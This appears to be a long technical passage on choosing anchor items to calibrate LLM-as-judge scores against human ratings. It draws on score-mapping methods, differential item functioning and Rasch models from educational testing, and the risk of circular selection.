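With a penalty, an item's merits can outweigh a single fault, whereas a hard cut-off rejects the item for that fault alone. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) uses a cut-off to build reference scores for testing LLM raters. It discards every item whose human scores have a standard deviation above 1.0, then takes the median rating of each remaining item. This rule would keep C, whose standard deviation is exactly 1.0, but discard an item at 1.01 even if it were better in every other way. The rule needs individual ratings, so the study applies it only to datasets that include them and accepts the single published score in the others.

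A cut-off also doesn't fix how many items pass, while ranking by a penalty yields as many anchors as the evaluator asks for, even from a pool with no good ones. It makes sense to use a cut-off to remove items with faults that no merit can offset, such as too few ratings or a wide spread in human scores, and then a penalty to rank the rest. In the example, a limit of 0.5 on the human standard deviation would remove C at every value of λ.

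The closest published rule for choosing anchors comes from image rating. In *Adaptive Image Quality Assessment via Teaching Large Multimodal Model to Compare* (2024), a model called Compare2Score rates an image by comparing it with a few anchor images that people have already scored. The researchers divided a collection of images into five quality intervals and, from each, took the image with the smallest variance in human ratings. This amounts to λ = μ = 0 with a separate rule for coverage. Taking more than one anchor per interval did not help. With the quality range covered, drawing the anchors from either of two other collections changed the rank correlation with human scores by at most 0.01 on each of six test datasets.

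*From Structure to Validity* (2026) relies on LLM judges alone, and it selects rubric criteria rather than anchor items. Its objective combines four quantities computed from the scores of several judges: how much the scores vary across responses, how closely the judges agree on each response, whether the judges spread the responses out to a similar degree, and how much the criteria overlap. Overlap is measured as the highest positive rank correlation between any two criteria. A similar measure would be useful for anchors, because two nearly identical essays teach a judge little more than one. Educational testing also uses penalties to find anchor items, but these are sparsity penalties, which push small differences between groups to exactly zero.

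### Noise in the gap

The evaluator never sees an item's true gap, only the difference between two averages. Suppose n people rate the item and the judge scores it R times. Let δ be the true gap, the difference that would remain with unlimited ratings and runs. The observed gap d equals δ plus the error in the judge's mean minus the error in the human mean. If the errors are independent and average zero, their cross products vanish on average when we square d, which leaves

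expected d² = δ² + σ_H²/n + σ_J²/R

where σ_H² is the human variance and σ_J² the judge variance. The squared gap is therefore too large on average, even for an item that the judge scores perfectly. The selection score already includes both variances, so the gap term counts the same noise a second time:

expected score = (1 + λ/n) σ_H² + (μ + λ/R) σ_J² + λδ²

With λ = 5, two raters and a single run, human variance has an effective weight of 3.5 instead of 1, and judge variance has a weight of μ + 5. Items with few ratings also score worse than otherwise identical items with many.

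To correct for this, subtract the expected noise from the squared gap:

corrected squared gap = d² − s_H²/n − s_J²/R

Here s_H² and s_J² are the variances of the observed ratings and runs, computed with n − 1 and R − 1 in the denominator, so the correction needs at least two ratings and two runs. The corrected value can be negative for a single item. Replacing negative values with zero is reasonable when ranking items, but the evaluator should keep them when averaging over many items, because removing them would push the average up again.

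The correction can reverse a ranking. In an example with λ = 5, two raters per item and a judge whose scores never vary, item X has a true gap of zero and a human standard deviation of 0.7, and item Y has a true gap of 0.5 and a human standard deviation of 0.2. Without the correction, the expected scores are 1.72 for X and 1.39 for Y, so Y looks better because its score is lower. After subtracting the noise, they are 0.49 for X and 1.29 for Y, so X ranks first.

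In the worked example, with five raters and four runs per item, the order stays the same, but noise still affects how reliable each gap is. B's gap of 1.2 has a standard error of 0.10, so it is certainly real. C's gap of zero and D's gap of 0.1 have standard errors of 0.45 and 0.42, so the judge could easily be half a point off on either item, yet the gap term rewards both as if agreement had been established.

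### Terms for the whole set

Scoring items one at a time can't ensure that the selected set covers the scale. When judges compress grades toward the middle, the gap penalty counts against anchors at both ends. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* ran 18 open-weight models on 1,000 school essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. The models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for people. Essays with a human score of 6 received an average of 4.00 from the models, and a gap of two points adds 4 to the selection score when λ = 1. Essays with a human score of 1 received an average of 2.15, which adds about 1.3.

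An evaluator can add two terms for the set as a whole:

set score = sum of item scores + α × coverage shortfall + β × distance from the pool

The coverage shortfall counts missing anchors. If each level should have at least five and one level has only two, the shortfall is three. The distance from the pool measures how much the anchor set differs from the full pool in its human scores, its gaps or its content. This form is also a reconstruction, and someone has to choose the weights α and β as well.

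Coverage and representativeness conflict when scores are unevenly distributed. Only 10 of the 1,000 essays had a human score of 6, so a representative set of 32 would contain 0.3 of them on average, while even coverage would require about five. Examples in a prompt need coverage, but a score map that matches the overall distribution of scores needs representative anchors or weights that restore each level to its share of the pool.

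*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses representativeness alone to choose which items people should rate. The method draws 20 random subsets from a pool of items that several LLMs have scored, and measures how well the judge under test agrees with the other LLMs in each subset. People then rate the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole pool. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this reduced the error in the estimated human–judge agreement by 18.7% on average compared with random subsets. It also reduced the number of human ratings needed by 32.5%.

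Although the judge takes part in this selection, the rule selects for typical rather than high agreement, so it has no built-in bias towards the judge. It does assume that if LLMs agree with each other to a typical degree on a subset, they also agree with people to a typical degree on it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found large differences between these two kinds of agreement on some rubrics, so the assumption needs checking on each task.

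### A search for representative anchors

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (September 2026) reports the fullest published test of selected anchors. It uses CANDOR, a set of recorded conversations between strangers who were told to talk for at least 25 minutes. The participants answered a survey afterwards, and the researchers used it to score how successful each conversation was, from 0 to 1. They could compute this score for 1,636 conversations. Four models scored the same conversations from 0 to 10, using the audio or the transcript.

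The researchers looked for anchors and a score map that bring the judges' scores close to the human scores in Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount the scores in one distribution must move to match the other. For two lists of equal length, we can calculate it by sorting both, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the absolute differences. If the human scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge's are 3, 3, 4 and 4, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the distance is 1. The calculation ignores which item received which score, so a judge that gave the best conversation the lowest score and the worst one the highest could still have a distance of zero.

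For each anchor size (8, 32 and 128), a program drew 1,000 candidate subsets at random and kept the one with the smallest average distance for all judges except the one under evaluation. Leaving that judge out prevented the program from choosing anchors to fit its scores. The researchers then measured the distance on conversations outside the anchor set. The table gives the average over the judges for four of the seven options the researchers compared.

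| Score map | 8 random | 8 selected | 32 random | 32 selected | 128 random | 128 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Line with the smallest squared error | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Matching the mean and standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

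Selection helped most when anchors were few. When the map matched the mean and standard deviation, eight selected anchors did slightly better than 32 random ones. With the Wasserstein line, 32 selected anchors did as well as 128 random ones, and selection made no difference at 128. The remaining maps were a constant shift, multiplication by a constant, and a line that matches the lowest and highest scores. That line depends on two unusual conversations, and it did worse than no map, with a distance of 1.11 for 32 random anchors and 0.81 for 32 selected ones.

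Unlike the selection score, this search rewards a set if the map built from it works well on other conversations, and it doesn't require the judge to score any conversation correctly. An item like B would be a good choice if the judges' error on it were typical. The search also has no term for human variance, because the human score comes from the participants' own survey answers and not from a panel.

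The squared-error line gave poor results because it makes the distribution of scores too narrow. Its slope is r times the ratio of the human to the judge standard deviation, where r is the correlation between judge and human scores. The judges' rank correlations with the human scores were at most 0.32, and at r = 0.3 the mapped scores have only 30% of the spread of the human scores. Matching the standard deviations restores the full spread but makes the scores of single conversations less accurate. In units of the human variance, the mean squared error is 1 − r² = 0.91 for the squared-error line and 2 − 2r = 1.4 for the matched scores, compared with 1 for giving every conversation the human average. With a correlation this weak, matched scores can help compare distributions, but they are less accurate than the human average for estimating how people would score a particular conversation.

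An earlier experiment showed that matching distributions can have this drawback. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rescaled a model's score probabilities using the frequencies of human scores. The mean absolute error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries.

For practical use, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* provides one fixed set of 32 conversations and recommends matching the mean and standard deviation, which takes no numerical search. The researchers optimised this set over all available judges, so the leave-one-out results in the table don't show how it performs for those four judges. A new judge, however, would be in the same position as the judge left out. The human scores in the set range from 0.641 to 0.996, so the map has to extrapolate for any conversation below 0.641.

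The researchers also tested whether the maps carry over to other material. They collected 200 voice conversations in which a person booked or changed a flight with one of four AI systems or a human agent. They applied the maps from CANDOR without refitting and measured the average distance between different judges' score distributions.

| Score map | Success of the conversation | How human the agent sounded | How well it did the task |
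|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 1.44 | 3.08 | 2.31 |
| Matching the mean and standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The maps brought the judges' scores much closer together. Part of this may come from compression, since a map that halves the spread of every judge's scores also halves the distances between them. The test does not compare the mapped scores with human scores. A common scale lets us compare judges, but it doesn't make any of them better at recognising a good conversation. On pairs of these conversations, a rule that always picks the shorter one chose the conversation people considered more capable 65.0% of the time, and most judges did no better. Human raters agreed with each other 84.2% of the time.

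### Quantile matching and the number of anchors

A straight line can only shift and stretch the scores. Quantile matching, the method that Subasic and colleagues recommend, allows any non-decreasing map. It sends a judge score j to

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

where F_J(j) is the share of anchors with a judge score of j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ finds the lowest human score that reaches the same share. Their streaming version updates the counts after every new anchor, so an evaluator can start using the map before all the ratings are in. The invented figures below show how it works.

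| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, share of items | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 20% |
| Judge, cumulative | 0% | 5% | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Human, share of items | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Human, cumulative | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Judge score becomes | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The map reduces the Wasserstein distance from 0.85 to 0.55, but it never produces a 3, the most common human score. Half of the items have a judge score of 4, and any map gives them all the same new score. Averaging several runs of the judge would separate some of them.

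In the comparison of 17 methods, streaming quantile matching ranked first overall. Its median error on held-out items was 0.53 points, 31% below that of the raw scores, and its median Wasserstein distance was 0.26, 28% lower. A version that used the judge's whole distribution of possible scores for each item reduced the distance to 0.24. The method with the lowest absolute error beat quantile matching by only 0.01 points. All of the methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. A single map can't correct a judge that may be strict under one rubric and lenient under another.

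The coarseness of whole-number scores also limited the maps in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, which used a small number of human-scored essays to set the boundaries between score levels. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The best model reached 0.604 without a map. A single model reached only 0.538 with boundaries fitted on 100 essays, and 0.601 with 400. Averaging the three best models gives finer scores, and it raised agreement to 0.621 with 100 essays. Adding essay length raised agreement to 0.758, slightly above the 0.745 reported for two human raters. Length alone reached 0.688. Human scores rose with length much more strongly than the models' scores did, so most of the gain from adding length comes from fitting the map to the raters' preference for long essays. This makes the scores better only if the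 raters were right to favor long essays.

An early estimate of how many anchors are needed dates from 2024. Liu and colleagues treated the question as one of estimating how often each score occurs. They used the standard sample-size formula for a proportion,

n = z² p (1 − p) / e²

where p is the share of the most common score, e is the acceptable error and z depends on the confidence level. With p = 0.4, an error of 7 percentage points and 80% confidence, this gives about 80. They multiplied by 1.5 to allow for several score levels and arrived at about 120. At 95% confidence, the same calculation would give about 280. When they drew random samples from a set of human-rated stories, the distribution of scores settled down at between 100 and 200 items. Their anchors were items for a model to rank first, so that it could place the remaining items among them, but the calculation applies equally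 to distribution matching.

Later results are broadly consistent with that range for anchors in no special order. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 100 anchors left the error about 9% above its lowest point in the same run, and stopping after 200 left it 5–6% above. Careful selection can reduce the number needed, as with the 32 selected conversations. These figures are all for the overall distribution, and an evaluator who wants a separate map for each rubric or content type needs a set of this size for each.

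### Weighing the evidence in the estimate

Evaluators can also keep every item and balance people against judges when they estimate the scores. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for pairwise comparisons between chatbots. Their method minimises

human loss + λ × LLM loss

where each loss is the average error in predicting the comparisons made by people or by LLM judges. The method also estimates how much each judge favours the answer shown first or second, and removes that effect. With λ = 0, only the human comparisons count. When λ is infinite, the LLM judges determine the pattern of scores that they share, and in the simplest version the human comparisons decide only how far to stretch this pattern and whether to reverse it.

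Cai and colleagues derive when relying on the judges reduces prediction error. With N chatbots and n human comparisons, estimating every score from human data alone adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the error. Relying on the judges' shared pattern adds only about 1/(2n), plus a misfit that reflects how far human preferences depart from the pattern. With 20 chatbots and 800 human comparisons, the judges help as long as the misfit is below about 0.011. With 3,200 comparisons, the limit falls to about 0.003. If the misfit stays the same as human data grows, human data alone eventually predicts better.

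In the experiments, 21 LLM judges made more than 410,000 judgements on three benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, the method ranked 20 chatbots well from few human comparisons when it had all the LLM judgements. With fewer than 800 comparisons, human data alone did not always yield finite scores, because a chatbot that wins every comparison has no upper limit on its score. With only 2,000 LLM judgements, the version with infinite λ hardly improved as human data grew. The version with an adjustable λ did improve, because the human comparisons could correct the pattern itself.

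A comparison on which people and judges disagree stays in the data here and pulls the estimate toward the human view, whereas the selection score would discard an item like B. The two approaches also differ in how λ can be chosen. Cai and colleagues pick the value that best predicts each human comparison when the model is fitted without that comparison, using an approximation that avoids refitting every time. The selection score has no such target. If an evaluator picks λ by the size of the gap on the chosen anchors, a larger value never looks worse, because λ works by shrinking that gap. The evaluator has to compare values of λ by the error on human-rated items not used in the selection.

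## Equal scores and constant differences: what educational testing says about anchors

The selection score is higher for items that people and the judge score equally, but linking two scales only requires items on which the difference between the two sides is the same as it is elsewhere. For example, kelvin and Celsius readings of the same temperature always differ by 273.15, so one pair of readings is enough to convert between the scales even though the numbers never match. Researchers in educational testing have studied this problem for decades, because comparing two groups of students requires questions that link their results.

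### Agreement and invariance

Suppose a judge scores 19 of 20 answers one point above the human mean. The twentieth answer is a refusal, and the judge deducts a point for refusals. The deduction cancels the usual one-point difference, so the judge's score for the refusal equals the human mean. Selecting anchors by agreement therefore picks the refusal, the only one of the 20 answers that doesn't show the judge's usual difference from the human raters.

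An evaluator who uses the refusal as the anchor subtracts nothing from the judge's scores and leaves the other 19 a point too high. Using any other answer would subtract one point from every score, which corrects those 19 but makes the refusal's score a point too low. If the evaluator also treats the refusal's gap of zero as normal, the 19 ordinary answers look like the exceptions.

An item is invariant if it behaves the same way for both sides after allowing for their overall difference. The 19 answers are invariant in this sense, although people and the judge agree on none of them. Invariance and agreement select the same items only when the usual gap between people and the judge is zero, so selecting for agreement finds typical items only if the judge needs little correction.

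The ends of the scale can also produce misleading agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that scores one point too high can't give a 6 to an answer that people score 5, so the two scores match. Selecting for agreement would then favour top answers, where the judge's bias is hidden. Educational testing models reduce this problem by measuring differences on a scale that has no ends.

### The Rasch model and differential item functioning

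The simplest of these models is the Rasch model. It gives the probability that student i answers question j correctly as

P(correct) = exp(θ_i − β_j) / (1 + exp(θ_i − β_j))

where θ_i is the student's ability and β_j the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. Both are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. One more logit of ability raises the probability from 50% to 73% on a question of matching difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% on a very easy one. A constant difference in ability therefore produces smaller differences in raw results near the ends of the scale.

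Only the difference θ_i − β_j matters, so the zero point is arbitrary: adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) explains that the choice of zero point rarely matters for a single group but is crucial when comparing two, because their scales need a common zero.

If one group does worse on every question by the same number of logits, this appears in the model as lower ability. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that a question is harder for one group than for equally able students in the other. For example, a mathematics question about baseball scores may be harder for students who have never seen the game. With LLM judges, outputs take the place of questions, raters take the place of students, and a rater's generosity takes the place of ability. An output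 shows DIF if the gap between the judge and people is larger or smaller than usual.

The choice of anchor determines which questions appear to have DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrate this with five questions. The table shows how much easier each one is for the second group, in logits, after allowing for ability.

| Anchor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Change in the second group's estimated mean ability |
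|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of Q1 to Q3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Q5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

With Q5 as the anchor, the three sound questions seem to disadvantage the second group, and Q5 looks sound because the analyst has set its difference to zero. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is right. Wallin and Huang therefore distinguish an invariant item from an anchor item, which is any item the analyst uses to link the groups, whether or not it is invariant.

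Zeileis found the same reversal in a real exam. At the University of Innsbruck, 729 students took a mathematics exam of 13 questions in two sessions, with partly different questions on the same topics. When he anchored the comparison on question 1, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the sessions. When he anchored it on question 10, only three differed substantially, including question 1.

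He preferred the second result partly because there was good reason to expect question 10 to be equally difficult for both sessions. It was a system of three linear equations that differed only in its coefficients. A statistical method from *Anchor Point Selection* (2021) chose question 12 and led to similar conclusions. But analysts often lack such knowledge of the questions' content. Without it, they need DIF-free anchors to detect DIF, and have to detect DIF to find those anchors. *A Framework for Anchor Methods and an Iterative Forward Approach* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015) calls this a "somewhat circular problem".

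### Searching for anchors

Kopf and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing anchors on simulated tests, where they knew which questions had DIF. Each test had 40 questions, of which none, 15%, 30% or 45% had DIF of 0.6 logits. The groups had between 250 and 1,500 students each, and the second group was one logit less able on average. Depending on the setting, the DIF either always favoured the first group or favoured each group on half of the affected questions and cancelled out. They generated 2,000 data sets for each of 77 settings.

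The simplest method tests each question with all the others as anchors. It works well if the DIF cancels out, because the average of the other questions is then a fair reference point. If the DIF runs in one direction, it shifts that average. Suppose 18 of 40 questions are 0.6 logits too hard for the second group. For a sound question, the average over the other 39 is then off by 18 × 0.6 / 39 = 0.28 logits, so the question looks 0.28 logits too easy for the second group. A question with real DIF looks only 0.34 logits too hard, so the two kinds of question appear to have almost the same amount of DIF, in opposite directions.

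In the simulations with one-directional DIF, this method had the highest rate of false alarms in most settings. The rate rose with sample size because more data reduces the standard error without correcting the biased reference point. For a question of medium difficulty, the standard error of the difference between groups is roughly 0.2 logits with 250 students per group and 0.08 with 1,500. The false difference of 0.28 logits is therefore hard to distinguish from noise in the small sample but clearly significant in the large one.

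Iterative purification is meant to correct the reference point. The analyst tests every question against all the others, removes from the anchor set those that show DIF, and tests again with the remaining anchors until two rounds give the same result. If only a few questions have DIF, removing the worst ones moves the average closer to the sound questions, which makes the next round more accurate. But if many questions have DIF in the same direction, the first round can remove sound questions as well as faulty ones, and the mistake carries over to later rounds. Kopf and colleagues found that false alarms rose with sample size for purification too. Wallin and Huang point out that the procedure can settle on anchors that are not invariant.

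Forward selection avoids starting from the average. In the version that did best, the analyst uses each question in turn as the only anchor, tests all the others against it, and then ranks the questions by how few significant differences they produce. The analyst links the groups with the top question, tests the rest, and adds the next question from the ranking, repeating the last two steps until there are as many anchors as questions that currently show no DIF.

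The ranking favors whichever kind of question is in the majority. With 22 sound questions and 18 that share the same DIF, each sound question differs from 18 others and each faulty one differs from 22. In large samples, the sound questions therefore produce fewer significant results, but only by four tests out of 39. If the numbers were reversed, the faulty questions would rank higher. When 45% of the questions had DIF in the same direction, this method had a low false-alarm rate and detected more of the real DIF than the other methods did, but it needed more than 1,000 students in each group to keep false alarms low in every setting.

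Even anchors without DIF can distort the comparison if the analyst selects them by their results. Kopf and colleagues looked separately at the simulations in which all four selected anchors were free of DIF. These anchors shifted the scale in one direction, whereas four DIF-free questions picked at random left it in place on average. Sampling error had probably made some DIF-free questions look slightly like the ones with DIF, which brought them closer to the biased reference point. The shift shrank as the samples grew. Selecting anchors by human–judge agreement carries the same risk. If a judge scores every answer one point too high, an answer shows no gap only when its few human raters also happened to score it too high.

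The number of faulty anchors matters as well as whether there are any. One method in the simulations often found a completely sound set, but when it failed, a large share of its anchors had DIF and the false alarms were severe. Forward selection produced longer sets that more often contained a faulty question, but it did better because the sound questions outweighed the faulty one.

*Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015) compared seven ways of ranking candidates, with smaller DIF of 0.4 logits. When 40% of questions had DIF in the same direction, the four older rankings, including one based on purification, gave too many false alarms. With the three new rankings, false alarms fell as the samples grew. One of the new rankings starts from the p-values that each question gets when every other question serves in turn as the only anchor. It uses the average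 p-value of the question in the middle of the list as a threshold and ranks questions higher when more of their p-values exceed it. The threshold makes sense only if the middle question is sound, so the ranking assumes that at least half the questions are.

Kopf and colleagues excluded expert judgement from the comparison because earlier studies had found it unreliable for identifying DIF-free questions. The same caution applies to intuition about which outputs a judge will treat normally. The evidence for Zeileis's equation question is stronger than an expert's impression because its two versions shared a template.

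### Penalties instead of known anchors

Another approach estimates the DIF of all questions at once and penalises it. In the form that Wallin and Huang give for two groups, the analyst minimises

−log-likelihood + λ × Σ |δ_j|

where δ_j is the DIF of question j. This is a LASSO-type penalty, which adds up absolute values and so pushes small estimates to exactly zero. Questions with an estimate of zero serve as the anchors. A higher λ sets more of them to zero, and the analyst fits the model at several values to choose one.

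The selection score also has a λ, but it weights the whole gap, including the amount by which the judge usually scores higher than the human raters. The LASSO-type penalty applies only to departures from the overall difference between the groups. For the 20 answers above, the equivalent is to choose the offset c that minimises the sum of |gap − c|. This c is the median gap, which is one point. The refusal then has a penalty of 1 and the other 19 answers have none, whereas the selection score would penalise those 19 and not the refusal.

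The method assumes sparsity, meaning that DIF affects few questions. In Wallin and Huang's example, the median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is zero, so the penalty correctly identifies the three questions without DIF. If the values were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, the median would be 0.6, and the two questions without DIF would appear to have DIF of −0.6. The penalty would favour this wrong answer however many students took the test.

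Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, derive the conditions under which choosing the smallest sum of absolute DIF gives the right answer. In the Rasch model, it is enough for more than half the questions to be free of DIF. A smaller share can be enough if the DIF runs in both directions. For example, if 40% of questions are free of DIF, the median DIF is still zero when 30% are too easy for one group and 30% too hard, but not when the other 60% are all too hard.

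Chen and colleagues note that purification makes a similar assumption, explicitly or implicitly. They consider it reasonable for exams, where the aim is to find a few faulty questions that experts can revise or remove. The assumption is less secure for LLM judges, because exam boards write and review questions so that most will work for everyone, but nobody has screened a pool of chatbot replies to make sure a judge treats most of them alike.

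It is also unsafe to treat anchors selected with a penalty as if they had been chosen in advance. Wallin and Huang warn that confidence intervals computed this way are usually unreliable, because the same data are used to select the anchors and to compute the intervals. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by working directly from the sparsity condition without first selecting anchors, which gives valid intervals when the condition holds.

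### Recent uses with AI systems

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) faced this circularity in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which compares how often language models refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Their analysis treats 61 model configurations as the students, 315 prompts as the questions, and languages as the groups. Anchors are prompts that are equally hard to refuse in every language, after accounting for each language's overall effect.

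Purification failed here because no prompt counted as invariant across all ten languages after the researchers had removed those that models almost always or almost never refused. They instead measured each prompt's DIF between English and every other language, averaged the results and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest values. They assumed in advance that the DIF of these anchors was very close to zero, but didn't force it to be exactly zero.

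This ranking measures DIF before the anchors have established a common scale, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. To test the method, they ran 300 simulations per setting, planting DIF in a known share of the prompts. The table shows the percentage of the 40 selected anchors that had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Random choice | DIF balanced between directions | DIF as estimated from the real data | All DIF in one direction |
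|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | about 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | about 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | about 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method works very well when the DIF is balanced, even if half the prompts have it. When all the DIF runs in one direction, the method is only slightly better than chance if 40% of prompts have DIF, and worse than chance if 50% do. The reassuring results in the middle column are weaker evidence than the others because the DIF values used there come from a model that relied on the selected anchors. If those anchors were wrong, the "realistic" pattern would be wrong too, so Zhang and colleagues treat this simulation as a consistency check, not as independent validation. The simulated results show which DIF patterns would make the method fail, but not which pattern the real prompts follow.

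Purification can also change the ranking of AI models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for benchmark questions that favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over equally able models from another. They ran three rounds of purification and kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, balanced by topic and difficulty. They call these questions anchors, but used them to score the models, not to link two scales. To keep selection separate from scoring, they split the models into two halves by owner, used one half to choose the questions and scored the other half on them.

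The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 30.9% to 47.1% of pairs of models from different families with full scores within one percentage point of each other swapped places. Random subsets of the same size and balance typically reversed 11.4% to 25.2% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about the same. Close models from the same family also swapped places more often than with random subsets, so DIF between families explains only part of the effect. The experiment doesn't establish that the purified ranking is more accurate, but it shows that two defensible sets of questions can rank two close models differently. An evaluator who compares two similar judges on a selected set should expect their order to depend on the selection too.

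The closest use to judge calibration is Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*. They placed nine LLM raters, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale for hate speech that people had calibrated. The scale came from 11,143 annotators who had answered ten survey questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. The model extends the Rasch formula to ratings with several levels:

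log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log odds that a rater chooses level k over the level below it. On the right, θ_n is how hateful comment n is, δ_i is the difficulty of survey question i, α_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_k is the threshold for level k. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment and question values at those estimated from human ratings, then estimated each LLM's severity from its ratings of 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations.

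All nine LLMs were less severe than the median human. In this model, a severe rater has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful, so the LLMs flagged comments more readily. Comparing LLM and human scores comment by comment would have treated this shared tendency as disagreement. The Rasch model treats it as a constant for each rater and measures departures from that constant.

Of the 90 combinations of survey question and LLM, 30 differed significantly from what the LLM's overall severity predicted. All nine LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than predicted, but they were generally less likely than predicted to label a comment as dehumanising people, calling for violence or calling for genocide. The differences also depended on whom a comment targeted, with 82 of 126 combinations of LLM and target group significant. For example, all nine flagged comments about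 Muslims more readily than predicted.

Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from LLM ratings alone. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.916) but placed the survey questions about violence and genocide much further from the others than the human scale did. They compared the questions by aligning the two scales on a single anchor, the question about sentiment. The choice of anchor doesn't affect the spacing between questions, but it does affect which questions appear displaced, as in the Innsbruck exam. The LLMs agreed well with each other on the violence question (an alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds between its rating levels came out in the wrong order, so a higher rating didn't reliably mark a more hateful comment.

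### Limits of the parallel

The warning about exceptions that all run in one direction also applies to LLM judges. A judge that rewards length is likely to produce such exceptions, because it overrates long answers and has no matching error in the other direction.

The statistical methods carry over less well because there are few judges. DIF analyses compare large groups of students, whereas an evaluator often has several human raters and one judge. Running the judge 1,000 times isn't equivalent to testing 1,000 students, because every run shares the same tendencies. Even Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations come from only 16 models, each run at up to four settings.

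A more basic difference is that evaluators of an LLM judge treat the human score as correct, so the gap between the two scores on each rated answer estimates the judge's error directly. A random sample of rated answers gives the average error without any assumption about which answers are normal. In a DIF analysis, neither group is the standard and nobody can observe ability directly, so the analyst has to assume something about which questions are normal before separating ability from DIF. Exam analysts without known anchors therefore can't avoid circularity, but evaluators with human ratings introduce it only if they let the judge's scores decide which answers to keep.

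Finding the usual gap may also be the wrong goal for a score map. Suppose a judge scores 60% of answers correctly and overrates the other 40%, all of them long, by one point. The median gap is zero, so a successful search for invariant anchors would choose only from the 60%. A map fitted to those anchors would correct nothing, and the judge's average score would remain 0.4 points too high. Subtracting 0.4 from every score would fix the average but make the scores of shorter answers too low. The evaluator therefore needs a separate correction for long answers, fitted to the items that a search for invariance discards. An exam board can drop a question with DIF from the test, but the judge will still have to score long answers.

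## Why anchors chosen for agreement flatter the judge

Suppose an evaluator has human scores for a pool of answers, runs the judge on all of them, and keeps the answers where the human and judge scores are close. The judge's own scores then help decide which answers are kept. An answer that the judge scores inaccurately usually has a large gap between the two scores, so it is more likely to be dropped. The judge therefore makes fewer and smaller errors on the kept answers than on the whole pool, and an evaluator who treats the kept answers as typical will underestimate the judge's errors.

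The judge influences which items are chosen whenever the selection score gives any weight to the gap between human and judge scores. Whether selection removes the judge's errors first depends on what causes the large gaps. If they all came from mistyped human scores, the filter would remove only human mistakes, but some come from the judge. In the worked example of penalty weights, people scored item B consistently and the judge overrated it. A set of agreed items is harmless until someone uses it as evidence about other answers, by testing the judge on it, fitting a correction to it or ranking judges with it.

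### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping or circular analysis. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines double dipping as using the same data to select a subset and then to analyse it. This distorts the results unless the statistic in the analysis would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect.

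A brain scan records activity at roughly 100,000 points, so researchers often study only the points that respond to their experiment. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reanalysed scans of people who had looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to pick points that differed between conditions before splitting the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier trained on the first half appeared to identify both the task and the type of object in the second half with more than 90% accuracy, but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers.

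With the selection corrected, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. Circular selection had therefore produced a spurious result for the task and inflated the result for object type. Splitting the data didn't prevent this because both halves had already influenced the selection. Likewise, an evaluator who picks anchors by agreement and then sets half of them aside for testing still has a circular test.

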